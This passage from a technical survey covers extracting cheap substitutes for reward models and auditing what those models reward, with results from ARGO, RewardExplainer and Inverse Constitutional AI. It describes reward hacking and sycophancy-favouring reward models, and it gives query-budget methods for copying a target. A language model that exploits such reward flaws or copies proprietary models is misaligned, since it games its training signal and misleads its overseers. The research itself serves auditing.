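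Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the scores the reward model gives to the language model's own responses. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so the minimum time doubles if the variance is eight times smaller. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one would raise the variance, but researchers usually put reward models on a common scale before training, as Razin and colleagues did.

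Razin and colleagues tested the idea in a gold-and-proxy experiment, so their figures are direct evidence on fidelity. The target, a public reward model called ArmoRM, labelled pairs of responses. The substitutes differed in how many of their training prompts had responses from the language model they would later be used to train. The other prompts had responses from a public dataset. For comparison, the researchers also compressed the gaps between the target's scores without changing the order of the scores.

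| Training prompts with the language model's own responses | Variance | Agreement on its own responses | Agreement on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed target | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training a language model with the compressed target raised the target's original score much more slowly than training with less faithful substitutes. In the first few passes over the prompts, one substitute outperformed the original target, whose variance was just 0.256. After one pass, the correlation with the improvement in the target's score was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for agreement on the language model's own responses. The average of variance and agreement correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the compressed target, which the researchers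 designed to have perfect agreement and low variance, lowers the correlation for agreement. When training continued, the target's score stopped rising sooner with less faithful substitutes and sometimes fell.

The table also shows why an extractor might mix the two sources of responses. With half the prompts from each, the substitute's agreement with the target was two points below the best figure in the table on the language model's responses, and less than half a point below the best on the dataset's. A substitute trained only on the dataset's responses agrees well with the target on test pairs from that dataset, but on fewer than 59% of pairs from the language model, which are the ones it will have to judge.

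Agreement was an even weaker predictor in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). They used 13 public reward models to train each of four language models, again with ArmoRM as the standard. The rank correlation between a reward model's agreement with ArmoRM and the improvement in ArmoRM's score stayed below 0.4, and was negative in some settings. None of the 13 was an extracted copy of ArmoRM, and they differed in many ways besides agreement. The models that Wen and colleagues compared differed mainly in how many training labels were reversed, which probably made agreement a better predictor. Substitutes that an extractor trains in the same way with different query budgets may be closer to Wen and colleagues' models.

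Shang and colleagues also explain why some errors do no harm. If a substitute scores a response below the language model's current average, training will usually make that response rarer, so it matters little exactly how low the score is. Errors on responses that the language model almost never writes also have little effect at first. An error can even help when the language model often writes a mediocre response and rarely writes the best one. An exact copy of the target scores the mediocre response above average, so training may make it more common and then stall there for a long time. A substitute that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this.

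They used these ideas to modify the usual measure, so that ranking a pair wrongly doesn't count as an error if the worse response still scores below the language model's average. This version usually predicted results better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. Both versions worked much better on the prompts used in training than on RewardBench 2.

A substitute's size may affect how easily a language model exploits it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training language models for reasoning, compared reward models of different sizes. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while with a 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, did not always produce better language models. These reward models were not extracted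 either, but an extractor will often choose a small substitute to save money.

### Querying the optimised model's responses

A substitute usually learns from responses generated by the original language model. As training changes the language model, its responses become less like those, and the substitute's scores become less reliable. An extractor can save part of the query budget for this stage and query the target on the new responses.

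*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. The target had 7 billion parameters, the language model 410 million, and most of the substitutes 70 million. In each round, the language model from the previous round wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the target labelled the pairs, and a new substitute learned from the labels. The researchers then trained the language model against the new substitute for 6,000 steps of PPO with almost no penalty on KL divergence. They repeated most of the experiments eight times.

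After one round, the target's average score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence when the language model restarted from its original weights each round. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200. Improvements were small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

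Part of the benefit came from having more data, because the combined set had grown to 4,000 comparisons by the last round. But a substitute trained on only the newest 1,000 also did much better than the first one, which had been trained on the same number, so the source of the responses must matter too. Wolf and colleagues did not test a substitute trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original language model's responses, so we can't tell how best to divide a fixed budget of 4,000 between rounds.

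Fresh queries helped much less if the language model continued from its over-optimised weights, and the target's average score then stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the original and over-optimised weights allowed some recovery, but not in the most over-optimised runs. An extractor should therefore keep the original language model and restart from it after improving the substitute.

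Combining the substitutes from all rounds worked less well than training on their combined data. Averaging their scores or weights gave about the same result as using only the latest substitute. With substitutes of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores worked better and came close to training on all the comparisons together.

Having the target score a few optimised responses is also the way to detect over-optimisation with the fewest queries. In the example of the faulty substitute, suppose the target scores 100 responses that the substitute picked at N = 1,000. The target's scores would average about −0.7, with a margin of error of ±0.6, while the substitute's would average close to 5. That gap would reveal a fault that appears in only about two of 1,000 random test pairs.

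## Substitutes that people can read

A neural substitute lets an extractor run unlimited tests, but it is as opaque as its target. Its weights don't show whether it prefers a response for being correct or for sounding confident, so the extractor still has to find out by experiment. A substitute can instead be made of named criteria, such as a list of grading instructions or a weighted sum of a few features. It will often match the target less closely, because a page of criteria can't express everything a large network has learned. But people can read it, dispute its criteria, and notice preferences that the developer never intended.

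Accepting lower agreement in return for readable criteria makes little sense for someone who only wants cheap scores. It can make sense for someone who wants to know what the target rewards, as long as the criteria really are the target's. High agreement doesn't guarantee that they are. A language model usually has to apply the criteria, and its own preferences then become part of the substitute.

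### A weighted sum of named features

An early version of this idea comes from Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They had a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and readability, and added the response's length as a fourteenth. They put all the features on a common scale and fitted one coefficient for each:

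$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{14}\lambda_j\big(r_j(q,a)-r_j(q,b)\big)\Big)$$

Here *r*ⱼ is a response's value on feature *j*, and λⱼ is the coefficient.

This is a linear reward with *d* = 14. The error bound of Zhu and colleagues depends on *d*/*n*, so a model with fewer coefficients needs fewer comparisons. Here, 500 comparisons provide about 36 per coefficient. An extractor who instead retrained the output layer of an 8-billion-parameter language model would typically have 4,096 weights to fit, and would need about 146,000 comparisons for the same ratio. Rating the features uses no target queries but takes 13 calls to the rating model per response. If the target rewards something that none of the features reflects, the resulting disagreement is part of the floor.

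Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate samples of between 100 and 10,000 comparisons, though the labels came from humans rather than a target model. They then checked how far the two models' scores diverged under best-of-N. The compositional models were stable above about 500 comparisons, while ordinary neural ones remained inconsistent, especially with little data. This supports the argument about coefficients but doesn't show that a substitute would match its target, since a model that scored responses by length alone would be perfectly consistent and could still be a poor copy.

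Go and colleagues also fitted their models to the labels of two public reward models, which is extraction in the strict sense. They used each substitute to select responses by best-of-N and recorded the average scores from both substitute and target as N grew. For conversations with an assistant, the rank correlation between the two averages was 0.93 for a compositional substitute and 0.67 for a neural one built on the same language model, Flan-T5-XL. For questions from an online forum, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.06, respectively. The compositional substitute therefore held up better under optimisation by this measure, which compares averages rather than agreement on individual pairs. With GPT-3.5 as the rating model, the correlations were at least 0.98, but the researchers tested that version only up to N = 16, compared with 256 for the others.

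The coefficients are less informative than they look. Both rating models produced substitutes for the same human comparisons of assistant conversations:

| Feature | Coefficient with GPT-3.5 ratings | Coefficient with Flan-T5 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Attention to the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
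| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |

Detail and accuracy matter in both columns, but the first suggests that people like readable responses and the second suggests that they dislike them. Most of the features are positively correlated, so the regression can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions much. The two rating models may also score readability by different criteria.

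*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version with 89 criteria, chosen from 329 that the researchers derived from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They fitted the weights to rankings by the language models they were about to train, so the target was not a dedicated reward model. When the labels contained a gender bias, neural reward models largely reproduced it, while the weighted sum reproduced much less. This is useful if the weighted sum is meant to replace a biased target, but it makes the sum a poor tool for finding the bias.

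### Principles drawn from the target's choices

In both of these methods, the researchers fix the list of features before fitting. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, derive the criteria from the comparisons instead. They look for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible. A language model first proposes principles that would explain the choice in each labelled pair, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the algorithm keeps the principles with the highest scores, calculated as correct choices minus incorrect ones.

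The testing step is essential because plausible explanations are easy to generate and many are evidently wrong. Without it, performance fell on every dataset in the comparison, and was no better than chance on labels that went against the language model's own preferences.

Findeis and colleagues used human and synthetic labels rather than a reward model's, but their budgets were as small as an extractor's might be. In one experiment, they reversed a set of human preferences and derived a constitution, a short list of principles, from 65 of the reversed pairs. On 65 new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time with the constitution and 27% without it. With 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and 324 for testing it, the figures were 61% and 34%, so five times as many labels brought no improvement, perhaps because a short list has no room for more principles. A fine-tuned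 reward model did worse than the constitution with this little data, though they expect that one trained on extensive data might do better.

They reversed the labels because GPT-4o did about equally well on the original ones with and without the constitution. A rubric's agreement, like a neural substitute's, therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, which here is the judge's agreement without the rubric.

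Fidelity depends on the judge as well as the principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when given the constitutions that GPT-4o had written for the reversed labels. A reader who interprets the principles differently from the judge will predict different choices.

Later methods also learn criteria from preference data. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) treats reward modelling as a search over written rubrics, and *CDRRM* (2026) keeps a rubric only if a language model using it reproduces the recorded preference.

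### ARGO

OpenAI researchers applied the approach to actual reward models in March 2026. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, call their method ARGO, for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It uses two language models. One, the policy, writes rubrics and learns from the results. The other, the judge, is a reasoning model that applies them and never changes. Each round has four steps:

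1. The policy writes a batch of candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to pairs of responses that the target has already scored. The rubric's score is the judge's agreement with the target.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the policy more likely to write high-scoring rubrics.
4. The policy's prompt for the next round includes feedback on which earlier attempts worked.

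Agreement here means matching probabilities. The objective is to minimise the average KL divergence between the target's preference probability *p* and the judge's probability with rubric *c*, written *p̂*_c:

$$\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,\ \hat p_c)\big]$$

The target needs to score each pair only once because the recorded answer can be reused for every later rubric, so further rounds require judge calls but no target queries. The post shows how accuracy improves over training rounds, but not how it varies with the number of queries, and it doesn't give the dataset size. Sodhi and colleagues say only that their datasets were much smaller than those used to train the reward models. ARGO is evidence that a rubric can imitate a reward model, but it doesn't establish how many target queries that takes.

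They extracted rubrics from two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A) and one on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (population B). Rubrics for A give the most weight to relevance and concrete output, and score such output highly even if it has "minor inaccuracies". They also reward a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. Rubrics for B reward the exact answer with few extras, penalise invented details, and favour short refusals. If A's rubrics are accurate, training against that reward model could make a language model more agreeable and more willing to guess.

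The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, which may explain some of the contrast. Having both reward models score the same pairs would avoid this problem. A third reward model rated the appearance of web pages. Its rubric ranked content, layout and typography above usability, and in one example the reward model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons didn't work.

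For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in human labels, leaving a pattern that a rubric can capture more easily. But the post defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If that definition also applies here, the test favours the rubrics trained on the reward model's labels, because the same model supplied the answers. The labels probably also differed in format, since the reward model returned probabilities and the users presumably made bare choices. Testing both sets of rubrics on held-out user choices would help separate these explanations. If smoothing is the main reason, the rubrics trained on the reward model's labels should be more accurate there too.

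The rubrics also became harder to interpret in one respect as they improved. For population B, early rubrics contained explicit rules, such as capping the overall score at 3 for instructions that facilitate harm. Later ones assigned percentage weights to categories. The most accurate ones dropped most rules and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, so a reader of the final rubric can tell which criteria matter but not how much each one matters.

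Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether deleting an unwanted line from a rubric would change a language model trained with it. Experiments by Gaebler and colleagues suggest that such edits can work. The researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments, lowered the weight on liberal ones, and trained three language models to imitate the highest-scoring responses. The models then gave more conservative responses, even on political topics absent from the training data. However, the experiments did not use reinforcement learning.

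### What a given level of agreement allows one to conclude

If a substitute agrees with its target on 95% of pairs and prefers the longer response on 70% of them, the target must prefer the longer response on between 65% and 75%, because the two models disagree on only 5% of pairs. At 76% agreement, the range widens to between 46% and 94%, so the target may not favour longer responses.

Claims about one kind of pair are weaker still, because all the disagreements could be among those pairs. If they make up a share *s* of all pairs and overall agreement is *F*, the target's rate on them can differ from the substitute's by up to (1 − *F*)/*s*. The table gives this margin in percentage points, excluding sampling error.

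| Agreement | Claim about all pairs | Claim about 20% of pairs | Claim about 2% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | ±24 | No limit | No limit |
| 90% | ±10 | ±50 | No limit |
| 95% | ±5 | ±25 | No limit |
| 99% | ±1 | ±5 | ±50 |

These are worst cases, and they apply to neural substitutes as much as to readable ones. An extractor who already has a feature in mind can do better by counting how often the target ranked the response with that feature higher in the recorded answers. The readable substitute is most useful for suggesting which features to count.

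A readable rubric can easily omit an important preference and still agree closely with its target. If a target favours responses that mention a certain company, and this preference decides 2% of pairs, a rubric that matches every other choice but doesn't mention the company still reaches at least 98% agreement. If it gets half of the affected pairs right by chance, it reaches 99%. For a rubric at ARGO's level of 76%, the missing preference would account for at most 2 of the 24 points of disagreement, and the total would not reveal it. The preference could still do harm, because a language model that learns that mentioning the company raises its reward may do so in most of its responses.

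Some methods discard such preferences deliberately. By default, Findeis and colleagues' algorithm drops any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of pairs, to avoid rules that don't generalise. Keeping these principles would not help much without more data. In one dataset of 648 human preferences, the principle of choosing the response that "assigns sole blame without context" was right 80% of the time, but it applied to only about five pairs. Random guessing would get at least four of five pairs right about 19% of the time. Findeis and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a harmful principle as evidence that the data contain no harmful bias.

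An auditor can, however, use agreement to confirm a suspicion. Suppose the auditor adds a line about the company to the rubric and tests both versions on the same 1,000 pairs. If the line corrects 20 pairs and also shifts the judge's choice on 50 others at random, agreement rises by 2 ± 1.6 percentage points. That rise is just large enough to detect, but the auditor must already suspect the company to run this test.

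A criterion can improve agreement even if the target doesn't use it. For instance, longer responses tend to contain more examples. If the longer response also has more examples in 95% of pairs, a rubric that rewards length and one that rewards examples will agree with the target at rates within five percentage points of each other, and a random pair will rarely distinguish them. Findeis and colleagues make the general point that quite different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well.

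### Testing explanations with edits

An auditor can distinguish between the explanations by making pairs of responses for which they predict different scores. For example, the auditor can add 100 words without any examples to a response, or add an example while keeping the length the same, then see which change raises the target's score. Because everything else should stay fixed, a change in the score is evidence that the target responds to the edit, not just that two features occur together.

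He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use such edits to test explanations and to train a language model to write better ones. Given a prompt, two responses and which of them the target scored higher, this explainer names behaviours that might account for the difference. Another language model makes two edits for each explanation. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the score. Explanations that pass both tests become positive training examples, and the rest become negative ones.

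The table shows how this feedback affected an explainer built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, for three target reward models. Before the feedback, the explainer had learned only to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. Each test used 300 new pairs with three explanations per pair.

| Target | Prediction accuracy before | Prediction accuracy after | Both edits succeed before | Both edits succeed after |
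|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 73.6% | 91.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.8% | 86.2% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 86.8% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

For the 91.6% figure, a judge reads one explanation and picks the response that fits it better. The prediction counts as correct if the target scored that response higher. A high score on this measure is much easier to get than high fidelity, because the explainer already knew which response won and only had to name something the winner has more of. In one example, the prompt asks for a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit to be sorted into predators and prey, and only the winning response contains the word "herbivore". The explanation "uses the word herbivore" would produce a correct prediction even if the word had no effect on the target's score. A real test of prediction would apply explanations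 learned from some pairs to new pairs whose winner the explainer hadn't seen.

The edit tests are more informative about the target, and 48.4% of the explanations for FsfairX passed both. That is better than the 25% expected if each edit moved the score up or down at random, but it leaves more than half of the explanations without support. The tests are also lenient because any change in the right direction counts, however small, and He and colleagues report no comparison with the score changes from unrelated edits.

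Edits can also change more than they should. Two judges gave the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10 for changing only the intended behaviour, but one published example shows a possible side effect. The explanation was that the target gives higher scores to responses that state where their information comes from. The edit turned "FM system" into "According to the statement, FM systems." and the score rose from −1.8 to −0.6. The edit also corrected the plural, which could account for some of the rise. An earlier method, RATE, rewrites each response twice to correct for imperfect edits. If the second rewrite restores the original behaviour, an auditor can compare two texts that have both been through the rewriting model, and any unintended changes that model tends to make should largely cancel out.

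In another example, two responses give wrong solutions to 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, whose answer is −1. The first works through several steps and arrives at 24, and the second simply states 4 with 95% confidence. RM-Mistral-7B scored the first at 4.8 and the second at 2.4. Adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 3.6. On this pair, at least, the appearance of careful working raised the reward model's score.

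He and colleagues then looked for such faults more systematically. From 50 pairs, they kept the explanations that passed both edit tests and came from cases where the target disagreed with the human choice. For RM-Mistral-7B, these came down to six suspected biases, including padding and polished wording. They retrained each target on pairs designed to counter its suspected biases. FsfairX's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after retraining on the same amount of general preference data. The advantage over general data was 2.5 points for RM-Mistral-7B and only 0.4 for Skywork. These results give some independent support to the explanations for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but an outsider couldn't run this check because it requires the target's weights.

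### The query cost of edits

RewardExplainer needs far more queries than JudgeStealer, whose main experiments used 600. Its first stage uses 4,825 pairs scored by the target and its second uses 4,000, which comes to 17,650 scores unless the sets overlap. Each candidate explanation in the second stage needs two more scores, one for each edited response. He and colleagues don't give the number of candidates, but an average of three per pair would add 24,000 scores and bring the total above 40,000.

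An auditor who suspects one specific preference needs far fewer queries. To test the preference for the company, they could take 100 responses and make two edited versions of each, one that mentions the company and one that mentions something neutral. Having the target score the originals and both edited versions takes 300 queries. If the company mention raises the score more than the neutral one does in 70 of the 100 cases, the 95% interval is 70% ± 9 points. With random comparisons, the auditor would need about 5,000 to find 100 that the preference decides, and would still have to separate its effect from those of all the other differences between the responses.

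Some behaviours call for an edit to the prompt instead. Gaebler and colleagues note that a judge can't recognise sycophancy from a single response, because agreement with a user may be sincere. They remove the user's opinion from the prompt and compare the language model's original response with new ones it writes. With a reward model, the auditor can keep the responses fixed and have the target score one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, with and without the opinion in the prompt. If the agreeing response leads by 0.2 points without the opinion and by 1.0 with it, the target adds 0.8 points for agreeing with what the user said. Any constant that the target adds to all scores for a prompt cancels out. Each test takes four queries.
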